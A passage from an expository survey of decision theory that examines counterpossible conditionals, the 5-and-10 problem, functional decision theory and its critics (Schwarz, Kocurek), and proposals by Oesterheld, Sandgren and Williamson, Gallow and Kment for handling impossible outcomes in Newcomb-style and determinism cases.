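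| None of them | 0, loses | 0, ties |
| Only "it would yield 5" | 5, loses | −5, loses |

If we subtract 20 instead, the sure prize is worth −10, and the impossible action ranks higher with its score of 0. Gallow describes a similar failure for a possible action. You can pay 100 dollars for a bet that returns 1 dollar if a coin lands heads, so you are certain to lose at least 99 dollars. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would have landed. Then "If I took the bet, I would lose 99 dollars" and "if I took the bet, I would lose 100 dollars" are both false, so the bet scores 0 and the formula wrongly permits it.

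The agent doesn't have to be certain about its own action for the trouble to start. In the 5-and-10 problem, suppose that A gives probability 0.8 to being a program that takes the 5. If it is, taking the 10 is impossible, and if it isn't, taking the 5 is impossible. With prizes of 0, 5 and 10, and every counterpossible true, the scores are

- taking the 10: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 15 = 14
- taking the 5: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7

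so A should take the 10. After we subtract 10 from every prize, the scores are −12 and −7, and A should take the 5.

These calculations show what the formula does when applied without restriction. A vacuist's simplest reply is that the formula was never meant for impossible actions. It assumes that each available action would lead to one definite outcome, whereas an impossible action would lead to all of them. Vacuism is a claim about which sentences are true, so a vacuist can say that true counterpossibles shouldn't guide anyone's choice. But if A is a deterministic program that knows its own output, only one action is possible, so A has no alternatives to compare.

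A vacuist could instead divide each score by the sum of its probabilities. The impossible action would then score 15/3 = 5 on the original scale and −5 on the other, and would lose both times. The ranking no longer depends on an arbitrary zero point, but it now depends on which prizes we list. If we add a possible prize of 30, the average becomes 45/4 = 11.25, and the impossible action wins again.

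Other versions of causal decision theory don't avoid the problem. Lewis's version uses the value of an action given a theory of what depends on what. That value is an average weighted by conditional probabilities, which are 0/0 when the action has probability zero. James Joyce's version moves probability from each world to worlds where the agent performs the action, but there are no such worlds if the action is impossible. A vacuist's best option may be to ask about the machine instead of the algorithm. A machine that runs A could have run some other program, so "if this machine took the 10" isn't a counterpossible. Functional decision theory, as usually formulated, asks about the algorithm itself, so this option isn't available to it.

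### What a non-vacuist still owes the agent

Non-vacuism allows the correct answer but doesn't determine it. The formula works only if the probabilities of the outcomes add up to 1 for each action. Impossible worlds don't guarantee this, since A might get both 0 and 10 in one of them and no outcome in another.

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek discusses a more general version of this worry, raised by Wolfgang Schwarz. An agent that supposes a contradiction seems to give probability 1 to both a sentence and its negation, but the axioms of probability require the two probabilities to add up to 1. Williamson thinks giving up those axioms would be far too great a sacrifice. Kocurek replies that we can keep them by separating two uses of "not". The axioms use the theorist's "not", which is always classical. The agent's "not" may mean something else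 under the supposition, so the agent can be certain of "it is raining and not raining" in its own language without violating the axioms.

The agent also needs to know which impossible worlds are close. Nolan's condition doesn't help, because it only ranks possible worlds as closer than impossible ones, and A outputs 10 only in impossible worlds. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno proposed comparing impossible worlds by counting how many of their sentences conflict with the relevant background facts. Williamson objects that two worlds may each contain infinitely many sentences, which makes it hard to see how counting could produce a useful ranking. For the twin prisoner's dilemma, the ranking has to put worlds where A and its twin both cooperate closer than worlds where only A does. For Troll Bridge, it has to put worlds where the agent crosses and PA is consistent closer than worlds where it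 crosses because PA is inconsistent.

Kocurek doubts that any single ranking works in every case and suggests that artificial agents might learn which rankings lead to good results in typical situations. But such an agent could test a ranking only on the actions it takes, so it might never correct one that made the 10 look worthless.

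## Choosing by what would follow if one's algorithm answered differently

Functional decision theory (FDT) gives an impossible action a definite value. For each action, the agent considers what would happen if its decision algorithm output that action wherever anyone runs or predicts the algorithm. It then takes the action with the best result. A deterministic algorithm has only one output for a given input, so all but one of these suppositions are impossible. FDT therefore needs counterpossibles, or conditionals with impossible antecedents, that are not vacuously true. FDT also helps determine which impossible worlds are close, because it requires all copies of an algorithm to change together.

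### Three ways to score an action

Evidential, causal and functional decision theory all average the values of an action's possible outcomes. Let s be a state of the world, such as "the second box is full", and let V(a, s) be the value of doing a in that state. In the version that Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give, the score of a is the sum over all states of

- P(s | a) × V(a, s) in evidential decision theory
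- P(s | do(I take a)) × V(a, s) in causal decision theory
- P(s | do(my algorithm outputs a)) × V(a, s) in functional decision theory

The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each variable to those it influences. To apply it, we set one variable to a chosen value, recalculate the variables downstream of it, and leave everything else unchanged.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) applies the formulas to Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. In FDT, the prediction changes with the algorithm's output. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. The evidential formula gives the same numbers. In the causal formula, the second box has the same chance of being full either way, so the value of taking both is always 1,000 higher.

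The evidential formula is undefined if the agent is certain that it won't do a, because P(s | a) is then 0/0. Yudkowsky and Soares have evidential agents skip such actions, so an agent that is certain it will take both boxes takes both. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, sees no reason for this rule, since an undefined value isn't lower than a number. The "do" formulas don't have this problem because they set the variable regardless of its probability. An FDT agent can be almost certain that it will take one box and still value taking both at 11,000.

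This also solves the cosmic-ray problem, in which A values the 10 at 2 dollars because it takes the 10 only when its hardware fails. Suppose a fault has probability f, reverses A's choice and does 8 dollars of damage. If A's algorithm output the 10, A would average 10(1 − f) + (5 − 8)f = 10 − 13f. If it output the 5, A would average 5 − 3f. The 10 is better whenever f is less than 1/2.

FDT takes into account some correlations that causal decision theory ignores, but not all. In XOR Blackmail, an honest and accurate predictor finds out whether a house has termites, which would cost the owner 1,000,000 dollars. The predictor sends a letter asking for 1,000 dollars if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or if there are termites and the owner won't pay. An evidential agent that gets the letter pays, because paying is proof that the house has no termites. An FDT agent refuses, because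 its algorithm affects whether the letter comes but not whether there are termites. If the chance of termites is 1%, an algorithm that pays loses 10,990 dollars on average, while one that refuses loses 10,000.

### A graph with a node for the algorithm

The FDT formula needs a graph that contains the algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein described such a graph in 2015 to make updateless decision theory precise. An ordinary causal graph of the twin prisoner's dilemma has one node for each player's action, with arrows from both to the payoff and none between them. Their graph adds a node for the algorithm, with an arrow to each player's action. To value cooperating, the agent sets the algorithm's node to "cooperate", follows the arrows, and calculates the expected payoff. It does the same for defecting and takes the action with the higher expected payoff.

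The graph can also represent an imperfect copy of the agent. In one of their examples, the opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, so its action depends on the algorithm's node and on a random variable. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting has one of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. So the agent should cooperate with this opponent, but it should defect against one that matches its action less than 75% of the time.

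Yudkowsky and Soares give the algorithm a separate node for each observation it might make. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an agent that sees the second box full sets the node for "what my algorithm outputs on seeing a full box". If that output were "take both", the box would probably be empty and the agent would be using a different node. Assuming that the agent takes both boxes when the second is empty, a policy of taking only the second box when it is full has an expected value of 990,010, while a policy of taking both has an expected value of 11,000. The agent therefore leaves the extra 1,000 behind, even though it can see the million.

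### Finding the node and what changes with it

Soares and Fallenstein point out two gaps in this method. The first is how to find the algorithm in the world. The agent has to work out which algorithm a computer is running from a description of its transistors and voltages. A copy might also be written in another programming language or disguised. No program can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same answers, so an agent can at best recognise some of its copies. Causal decision theory has a milder version of this problem, because it has to identify the agent's action in the same kind of description.

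The second gap is how to tell what else would change if the algorithm's output changed. A program that calls the agent's code and copies the answer would clearly give a different answer. It is less clear whether the same is true of a program that contains no reference to the agent but usually gives the same answer, or of a predictor with a rough model of the agent. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* asks whether changing a person's algorithm would change their brother's, or whether changing an AI model's algorithm would change the next version's, and expresses doubt that such questions have answers.

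What an agent should do can depend on which facts its algorithm influences. In Andy Egan's Psychopath Button problem, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but you are fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it. Soares and Levinstein think the most natural graph has an arrow from your algorithm to whether you are a psychopath, since psychopaths are people who tend to act in certain ways. They also allow a graph in which psychopathy is a fixed condition that influences what you do. Suppose you think you have a 20% chance of being a psychopath, and pressing is worth −30 if you are one and 10 if you aren't, while not pressing is worth 0. In the first graph, pressing would make you a psychopath, so it is worth −30 and you shouldn't press. In the second, pressing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so you should.

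In Troll Bridge, the agent's decision similarly depends on whether the graph has an arrow from its algorithm to the consistency of PA. If the arrow is there, the agent refuses to cross, and if it isn't, the agent crosses and gets 10. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems depend on the same function when both compute it. PA's consistency isn't a computation of what the agent does, so it seems right to leave the arrow out. But a proof links PA's consistency to what the agent does, and their definition gives no reason to count that proof for less than a proof about a twin.

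Some writers prefer to avoid the question. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* ignores counterpossibles and uses a practical standard for when two algorithms are equivalent. Meulemans and colleagues aim to get FDT's behaviour from ordinary conditional probabilities, using agents that treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents. This avoids supposing anything impossible, but such an agent can still badly misjudge an action it almost never takes.

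### Whether the theory can wait for an account of counterpossibles

Yudkowsky and Soares first write their rule with an operator called "true", which would update the agent's beliefs to represent a situation where some false mathematical sentence holds. They don't know how to define this operator, so they require the agent to start with a graph of what depends on what. They argue that this is fair because causal decision theory also starts with a graph. But they acknowledge that Pearl explained how to learn causal graphs from observation and experiment, and that nobody has done the same for dependence on algorithms, which they call perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

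They nevertheless consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation must be a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs only a narrow kind of counterpossible, about how predictions and copies of it would differ if its output were different. People seem to reason about this fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them.

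The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks. A mathematician who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true can give it a probability, but an agent that has proved that it takes the 5 has already ruled out taking the 10. The example shows that people can reason about a contradiction before they recognise it as one, but FDT also has to work after the agent has recognised the contradiction.

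Yudkowsky and Soares have a better reply to the charge that FDT describes worlds that couldn't exist. They treat the imagined situations as tools that the agent builds from its beliefs, not as descriptions of real alternatives. The agent can therefore use them even if vacuists are right about conditionals with impossible antecedents. But then we can't use the truth of a conditional to judge which imagined situations are useful. Yudkowsky and Soares judge them by how much the agent tends to gain by using them, which requires already knowing what each action would lead to.

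They also consider avoiding counterpossibles by having the agent ask what it would get if it used a different decision function. They reject this because the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the function that the agent actually uses, d. If the agent imagines using another function, g, it must also imagine that everyone who predicts d does so as if d behaved like g, or the prediction would no longer be accurate. The agent is then supposing something false about d again.

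### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. He later published an edited set of his criticisms. Several concern FDT's central supposition, and one of these repeats the vacuist's argument from proofs by contradiction. If FDT's conditionals work like the ones in those proofs, then had FDT recommended taking both boxes, the second box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. FDT can't use such conditionals to compare actions.

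Another objection is that supposing a contradiction may break the laws of probability. Suppose that A outputs 5, and we ask what would happen if it output 10. In imagining this, A should presumably remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic, since otherwise it couldn't work out any payoffs. But the axioms and the definition of A's program together entail that A doesn't output 10. A probability function that assigns probability 1 to the axioms and the definition must also assign probability 1 to this conclusion, but the supposition requires it to assign probability 0.

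Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem by James Joyce, which they say covers functional decision theory (FDT). The theorem shows that agents whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions act as if they maximise expected utility. Schwarz replies that it requires the probabilities under each supposition to be coherent, and requires the agent to be certain, when it supposes an action, that it takes that action. FDT breaks the second condition in some blackmail cases. The agent values refusing to pay by supposing that its algorithm refuses, but under that supposition the blackmailer probably never writes, so the agent has no demand to refuse.

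Schwarz also points out that the supposition is very general. We have good models for supposing that a single event had gone differently, but FDT requires us to suppose that a function gives a different answer wherever and whenever anyone runs it. It isn't clear whether changing the function's answer to one problem would also change its answers to others. If it would, FDT might recommend an action in one problem because a different action is useful in another.

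The generality leads to odd advice even when the supposition is clear. In Schwarz's Procreation case, having children would make you miserable, but your father may have faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose there is a 50% chance that he did, and that a life without children is worth 60 to you, a miserable life with children 40, and never existing 0. If FDT recommended having no children, you would have a 50% chance of existing, for an average of 30. If it recommended having them, you would get 40. FDT therefore recommends having children, although you already exist and would get 60 by not having them.

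A commenter replies that if each father were certain to choose as his child does, the case would lead to an infinite regress of fathers and contradict itself. Schwarz answers that the case is possible because it doesn't assume certainty. Schwarz finds FDT's advice about blackmail and transparent boxes just as unreasonable, but admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts. Which agents do better depends on whether we compare them in the same situation or count how often each gets into a good situation.

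Schwarz also asks why an FDT agent has to suppose anything impossible. The agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses a in this problem", which is an ordinary possibility, since some agents do choose a. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that causal decision theory needs impossible suppositions too, because a deterministic agent can really take only one action. Schwarz answers that when we imagine someone taking one box, we imagine that their decision function recommends it, so there is no contradiction. A defender of FDT could perhaps say the same.

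### What "my algorithm" refers to

Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, develops this suggestion in a 2024 paper without defending FDT as a whole. Kocurek argues that counterpossibles are a smaller problem for FDT than either side thinks.

The argument depends on an ambiguity. Suppose the winning number in a lottery was 12. The sentence "The winning number could have been 7" is true if it means that a different ball could have come out of the machine, but false if it means that the number 12 could have been the number 7. Philosophers call the first reading *de dicto*, because it is about whatever fits the description, and the second *de re*, because it is about the particular thing that actually fits it.

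"If my algorithm output 10" is ambiguous in the same way. The *de dicto* reading is "if whatever algorithm I had output 10", which is possible because an agent could have had a different algorithm. The *de re* reading is about the particular function that the agent actually runs. That function's output is a mathematical fact, so a different output is impossible. Soares and Levinstein say that they use the *de re* reading.

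Kocurek argues that the *de dicto* reading gives FDT's supporters the answers they want in the standard cases. In Newcomb's problem, if your algorithm, whatever it is, had recommended taking one box, the predictor would probably have noticed and filled the second box. This reading also suits people better because most of us don't know which function describes how we decide, and that uncertainty should affect the values we give our options. Supposing that one particular function had a different output is relevant only if we are certain that function is ours.

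Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to imagining a different function is weak when the predictor learned about the agent by examining it. If the agent had used g all along, the predictor would have examined g and predicted its output, so we don't have to imagine that d behaves like g.

The objection is stronger when two agents arrive at the same function independently. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of humans and aliens at opposite ends of the universe who build calculators without any contact. Suppose that an alien in a prisoner's dilemma with you happens to run your decision function. If you had run a different function, the alien would still have run the original one. The alien's choice therefore stays fixed on the *de dicto* reading, which makes defecting the better choice, while both choices change on the *de re* reading, which makes cooperating better. Kocurek's first answer removes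 the impossible supposition, but here it also removes part of what distinguishes FDT from causal decision theory.

### Agents that know which function they run

Kocurek thinks the problem of counterpossibles returns for agents that satisfy a condition called *Counterfactual Robustness*. Let M be whatever algorithm the agent has, and let f be the function it actually runs. Write P(X ‖ Y) for the probability of X on the counterfactual supposition that Y. The condition is that, for every action a,

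P(M = f ‖ M outputs a) = P(M = f ‖ f outputs a) = 1

In words, the agent is certain that it would still run f, whether it supposes that its algorithm outputs a or that f itself does. The two readings then come to the same thing:

1. Suppose that M outputs a. By the condition, the agent is certain that M is f, so it is also certain that f outputs a.
2. Suppose instead that f outputs a. The agent is again certain that M is f, so it is certain that M outputs a.
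3. Each supposition makes the other certain. If two suppositions are equivalent in this way, they give every other sentence the same probability, so it doesn't matter which one the agent uses.

The steps rely on the assumptions that an agent is certain of whatever it supposes, and that it can swap two names when it is certain they refer to the same thing. Kocurek finds these assumptions plausible here but doesn't claim that they always hold.

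Few people meet the condition. Kocurek suggests that someone might come close after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or by becoming so convinced of a decision theory that they would follow it whatever it recommended. The condition is more reasonable for an artificial agent that can read its own source code, and FDT's supporters developed the theory with such agents in mind.

But an agent learns from its code only which function it runs now. Counterfactual Robustness also requires it to be certain that it would run the same function if its answer were different. Kocurek notes that this condition conflicts with Nolan's rule that every possible world is closer than any impossible one. Under that rule, the possible worlds in which the agent runs another function that outputs a are closer than any world in which f gives an output that it does not actually give. The agent should therefore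 conclude that if it had output a, it would have run a different function. So a program that knows its own code can use the *de dicto* reading, unless its designer has made it hold the code fixed.

### Keeping the probabilities coherent

For agents that do hold it fixed, Kocurek's second answer is to distinguish the agent's "not" from the theorist's, which responds to Schwarz's worry about the laws of probability.

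A mathematician who follows intuitionistic logic doesn't accept "X or not X" until there is a proof of one or the other, so they may be less than certain of it. This needn't violate the axioms of probability, because the axioms use the theorist's classical "not". We can give probability 1 to the claim that the mathematician's sentence X is either true or not true, while the mathematician remains unsure of "X or not X" in their own language.

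In the same way, an agent can suppose a contradiction without breaking the axioms. Kocurek combines this idea with the view that a supposition can change the meanings of words. To evaluate a counterpossible, the agent looks for a possible world and a reinterpretation of its words that together make the "if" clause true, then checks whether they also make the "then" clause true.

This answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't give the impossible action a value. A function that assigns probability 1 to taking the 10 and getting nothing can be just as coherent as one that assigns probability 1 to taking it and getting 10. The result depends on which reinterpretations the agent considers. Kocurek says that only some are reasonable and that context determines which, but leaves open how to identify them.

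### Back to five dollars or ten

Suppose A believes it will take the 5. On the *de dicto* reading, A asks what U would return if whatever program was in A's place output 10. U's code shows that the answer is 10, so A takes the 10. The spurious conditional "if A outputs 10, U returns 0" can't mislead A, because it is about A's actual code, while A's question is about whichever program makes the choice.

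Kocurek's first answer therefore works in this case, but it does so by replacing A with another program, an approach Benson-Tilsen considered. Someone still has to specify where A appears. The proof-based agent doesn't need that specification because it reasons about its actual code, but this also exposes it to spurious proofs.

*Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* proposes a similar idea for programs, called policy-dependent source code, in which an agent that acted differently would have had different code. A further difficulty arises if program A has read its own code, because another program in its place would have read different code, which somebody would have had to write. We can change these facts too, or suppose that the new program wrongly believes it is A. These details don't affect the 5-and-10 problem, because U depends only on which bill the agent takes. They do matter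 if another player reads the agent's code and rewards some ways of choosing more than others.

If A insists that it would still be A, the *de dicto* reading no longer helps, and A needs a graph. In this problem, the graph has one node for A's output, with an arrow to the payoff. Setting the node to 10 gives a payoff of 10, and the calculation doesn't use the fact that A takes the 5. Anyone who can read U can draw this arrow, but nobody yet has a general method for drawing others, such as an arrow to a predictor with a rough model of A or to a program that arrived at the same function independently.

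## Leaving impossible outcomes out

An agent facing a perfect predictor may be unable to rule out any of its own actions. It can still rule out some combinations of action and prediction, such as taking both boxes when the predictor predicted that it would take one. Functional decision theory (FDT) never considers this combination, but applying FDT requires the agent to know what depends on its algorithm. A simpler proposal is to exclude every outcome the agent knows to be impossible and compare the rest.

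### Crossing out two of the four cells

Oesterheld (2017), in *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes*, observes that each side finds its own answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, and asks how anyone could settle a debate when even the basics are disputed. The principle in the title is that an outcome known to be impossible should not affect a choice. People who disagree about causes, evidence or algorithms may still be able to agree on this principle, because we can state it without mentioning any of those.

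The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* treats a predictor that is never wrong as a limit case, in which it marks two of the four outcomes as impossible.

| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | ~~0~~ |
| Take both boxes | ~~1,001,000~~ | 1,000 |

With the impossible outcomes left out, taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000, so the agent should take one. It doesn't need a probability that the second box is full. Causal decision theory recommends taking both because that pays 1,000 more whether the second box is full or empty. But each of those comparisons depends on the payoff of an outcome that can't occur.

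The prisoner's dilemma between identical programs works the same way. In the calculation by Soares and Fallenstein, causal reasoning favours defecting because it counts the payoffs of 3 and 0 for a mismatch. Suppose we change only those two payoffs, so that after a mismatch the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 2. If p is the probability that the twin cooperates, the causal values are now

- cooperating: 2p + 2(1 − p) = 2
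- defecting: p + (1 − p) = 1

Causal decision theory now recommends cooperating, although we have changed only what the programs would get in situations they can't reach. Under Oesterheld's principle, this change should make no difference, and the agent should cooperate in both versions because 2 is more than 1. The Nirvana rule has a similar effect for an agent that plans for the worst case, by giving infinite reward to any outcome in which a prediction fails.

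The principle doesn't help if the predictor is right only 99% of the time, because all four outcomes can then occur. We also have to apply it only to combinations of action and circumstance, and not cross out everything the agent is certain won't happen. An agent that is certain it will take one box is also certain that it won't take both and get 1,000. If it crossed out that outcome too, it would have nothing to compare with taking one box. A would be in the same position in the 5-and-10 problem once it had proved that it takes the 5.

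### What an act would bring about

A causal theorist can agree that nobody will ever take both boxes and find the second one full, but deny that this makes the outcome irrelevant. On this view, an act is worth choosing because of what it would bring about, whether or not the agent expects to do it. If the second box is full, taking both would get the agent 1,001,000, even if no agent in that position ever does so.

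Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, defends this reply with a case that has no extra 1,000 to distract us. You can take the left box or the right box, which have the same contents. A predictor you know to be accurate put 100 dollars in each box if you were going to take the left one, and 10 dollars in each if you were going to take the right one. Crossing out the impossible outcomes leaves 100 for the left box and 10 for the right, so you should take the left. According to causal decision theory, it doesn't matter which you take, because either box would give you the same amount.

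Gallow grants that taking the left box is intuitive, but calls the intuition an illusion. As you lean towards the left box, you become more confident that each box holds 100 dollars. You therefore control what it is rational for you to believe about the money, which is easy to confuse with controlling the money itself. To dispel the illusion, Gallow asks you to imagine that you can see into the boxes while a friend chooses. Your friend values the left box at 90 dollars more than the right and would pay up to that much for it. You see 100 dollars in each box, so any payment looks like a waste to you.

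This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the choice changes what is in the boxes, but a supporter of Oesterheld's principle needn't think that. A friend who pays 50 dollars for the left box is certain to finish with 50, while one who takes the free right box is certain to finish with 10. The onlooker is correct that the right box would also have yielded 100, but the onlooker sees 100 only when the friend is going to take the left box. The two sides still disagree about whether the friend should act on what someone who could see the money would say.

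### A bet on what yesterday guarantees

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised cases in which the causal theorist's answer is harder to accept. They replace the predictor with the laws of nature. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, presents one of them as follows. You are certain that the laws are deterministic, so that the past and the laws together settle everything you do. You can raise your arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that the state of the universe yesterday at noon, together with the actual laws, guarantees that you keep it down. The payoffs in dollars are:

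| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | ~~10~~ | −1 |
| Keep it down | 1 | ~~−10~~ |

If you raise your arm, P is false and you lose a dollar. If you keep it down, P is true and you win a dollar. But you can't affect what happened yesterday or the laws of nature, so causal decision theory uses the same probability p for P when valuing both acts. Raising your arm is then worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and keeping it down is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. Raising your arm is therefore worth 9 dollars more whatever p is, although it is certain to lose money. Kment compares raising your arm to betting that you are not taking that very bet.

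Some causal theorists would raise the arm, since the table has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. Those who want to take both boxes but keep the arm down need a reason to leave out outcomes in one case and not the other.

### A bet on the laws themselves

In another of Ahmed's cases, you are a scientist who is almost certain of a deterministic system of laws, L. You must endorse L or deny it, and you care only about being right. Obviously you should endorse it. But causal decision theory permits you to deny it if we combine the theory with David Lewis's account of counterfactuals. On that account, the closest worlds in which you act differently have the same past as ours until just before you act, when a small "miracle" breaks our laws. The argument has two cases:

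1. Suppose that you endorse L and are right. The past and L together guarantee that you endorse it, so a world with the same past in which you deny L must break L. If you had denied L, then L would have been false, and you would have been right.
2. Suppose that you deny L, but would have been right if you had endorsed it. Then L is true in the closest worlds where you endorse it, and those worlds share our past. If L were true in our world too, the same past would have made you endorse it here. You didn't, so L is false, and you are right to deny it.

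Whenever you would win by endorsing L, you would also win by denying it. You must therefore be at least as confident of winning if you deny L as if you endorse it, and causal decision theory permits you to deny L no matter how strong your evidence for it is.

Oesterheld's principle doesn't help here because you don't know which act L would make you perform. As far as you know, L could be true whether you endorse it or deny it, so there is no outcome to leave out. The mistake comes from letting the laws change with your choice.

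### Ignoring what the laws forbid

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, adapt causal decision theory to the first kind of case. (This is Timothy Luke Williamson, not the Timothy Williamson who defends vacuism.) For each act a, the agent ignores any state of the world that could be combined with a only by breaking the laws. If D is the claim that one of the ignored states holds, the score of a is the sum over the remaining states of

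P(s | not D) × V(a, s)

Standard causal decision theory can leave out a whole column of a decision table by giving that state probability zero. This version can also leave out a single cell. In the arm bet, it leaves out P when calculating the value of raising your arm, and not-P when calculating the value of keeping it down. Raising your arm scores −1 and keeping it down scores 1, so you keep it down.

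Sandgren and Williamson deny that their rule is a form of evidential decision theory. The agent ignores an outcome because trying to bring it about is futile, not because the act is evidence against it. On their view, the agent therefore still takes both boxes in an ordinary Newcomb's problem, where the laws of nature allow the predictor to be wrong. They leave open whether an agent should also ignore outcomes that an oracle or a god has ruled out. In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, an agent following their rule would presumably cooperate, because identical machines with identical inputs can act differently only if one breaks the laws.

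James Joyce replies to Ahmed differently, arguing that the arm bet isn't a real decision. If each state of the world allows only one act, then you couldn't have done anything else, and so you couldn't have done better. Sandgren and Williamson answer with a case in which each state rules out just one of three acts.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | ~~100~~ | 0 | 0 |
| Act B | 10 | ~~0~~ | 10 |
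| Act C | 10 | 10 | ~~0~~ |

Two acts are possible in every state, so this is a real choice even by Joyce's standard. An agent that counts every cell will take act A if it is confident enough of state 1, even though act A can only yield 0. Ignoring the impossible cells gives act A a score of 0 and the other acts 10 each. This is a strong case for leaving out individual impossible outcomes, because rejecting act A seems right even to someone who would take both of Newcomb's boxes.

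Leaving impossible outcomes out means giving up a principle that most causal theorists rely on, which is that one act is better than another if it does better in every state the agent can't influence. Raising your arm does better in both columns, yet Sandgren and Williamson reject that choice. They also haven't settled what to do when you are 99% sure that an outcome would break the laws. If only certainty justifies ignoring an outcome, a 1% doubt is enough to make you raise your arm. A lower threshold avoids this but has to be set somewhere. They also consider requiring the agent to know that the outcome would break the laws, but they don't choose among the three options.

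Their rule also permits an act only if at least one state is compatible with it. If A is certain that its code rules out taking the 10 in every state, such a rule forbids taking the 10. This has the same effect as ranking the impossible action worst, so it can't help an agent misled by a spurious proof.

### Keeping the laws in place

The selective rule doesn't solve the scientist's bet, because no outcome in that case is known to break the laws. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) offer two ways to keep the laws the same whatever the agent chooses.

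One way is to use impossible worlds. If L and the past guarantee that you endorse L, then a world with the same laws and the same past in which you deny L is impossible. We can still consider that world, and in it L is true and your denial is wrong, which is the result we want. To make it the closest world in which you deny L, Williamson and Sandgren have to give up Nolan's condition that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one.

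The other way is to read the bet as about the laws of this world in particular. If you had denied L, L would have been false in the world you would then have been in, but still true of this world, which is what the bet concerns. Someone could stipulate that the bet is not about this world. Williamson and Sandgren reply that you would then not face a genuine decision, because your choice would affect which facts about acts and outcomes hold.

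Reading bets this way also allows some strange ones. Suppose a bet costs you 10 dollars if you actually take it and pays 100 dollars if you actually don't, while refusing it yields nothing. If you think there is a 10% chance you will take it, causal decision theory values taking it at 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = 89 dollars, even though nobody can win the bet by taking it. Williamson and Sandgren therefore still need the rule for ignoring impossible outcomes, whichever of their repairs they adopt.

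*Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) keeps both the laws and the past fixed by changing the logic of counterfactuals. In its example, you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle ever happens, and you choose between two bets. Bet a pays 10 dollars if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet b pays 1 dollar if there is no miracle and 11 dollars if there is one. On Lewis's account, whichever bet you take, choosing the other would have required a miracle. So if you take a, you would have got 11 dollars by taking b, and if you take b, you would have got nothing by taking a. Causal decision theory therefore recommends b, although you are certain it will pay only 1 dollar.

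Gallow represents the case with a causal graph in which no arrow runs from your choice to whether there is a miracle. Changing the choice then leaves the laws intact, so a is worth 10 and b is worth 1. The same method keeps the initial state of the universe fixed. But if the laws and the initial state would both have been the same, it seems to follow that you would have made the same choice. Gallow avoids this conclusion by rejecting the rule that if Q and R would both be true under a supposition, so would anything they jointly guarantee. Berto and colleagues restrict a similar rule only for impossible suppositions, whereas Gallow rejects this one even for ordinary suppositions, such as choosing the other bet.

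This doesn't help with the bet about raising your arm. In that bet, you don't know whether P is true, and raising your arm pays 9 dollars more either way. Raising your arm looked better in the first place because we compared the options while holding P fixed.

### Assuming that the act is possible

Kment tries to handle both of Ahmed's cases with one rule. When you value an act, you assume it is compatible with all the facts your decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws. You then ask what outcome would follow from the act given those facts. If raising your arm is compatible with the past and the laws, P is false, so raising it is worth −1. For the scientist, endorsing L is worth the probability that L is true given that the past and the laws allow endorsing it, which is usually high if L is probable.

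Kment's rule gives the same values as evidential decision theory if you are certain that the unaffected facts settle what you do, and the same values as causal decision theory if you are certain that they don't. Otherwise it gives a weighted average of the two.

Kment also argues that Sandgren and Williamson's rule misses some impossible ways of winning. Suppose that a coin with a 60% chance of tails landed yesterday. Raising your arm wins a dollar if P is true or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins a dollar if P is true and the coin landed tails. You can win or lose with either act without breaking any law, so on Kment's reading their rule excludes nothing. Under the rule, raising your arm is worth 0.6p + 0.4 and keeping it down is worth 0.6p. But if you raise your arm, P is false, so you win only if the coin landed heads, a 40% chance. If you keep it down, P is true, so you win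 if the coin landed tails, a 60% chance. Treating P and the coin's result as separate facts would give the right values. So whether an outcome counts as impossible can depend on how much detail we describe it in.

Kment's rule also has surprising results. Suppose you are 60% confident that L is true and makes you deny L, 10% confident that L is true and makes you endorse it, and 30% confident that L is false and leaves your act to chance. You are then 70% confident that L is true. But endorsing L is possible only in the second and third cases, so its chance of being right is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1/4. Denying L is possible only in the first and third cases, so its chance of being right is 0.3/(0.6 + 0.3) = 1/3. Kment accepts that you should deny L even though you think L is probably true.

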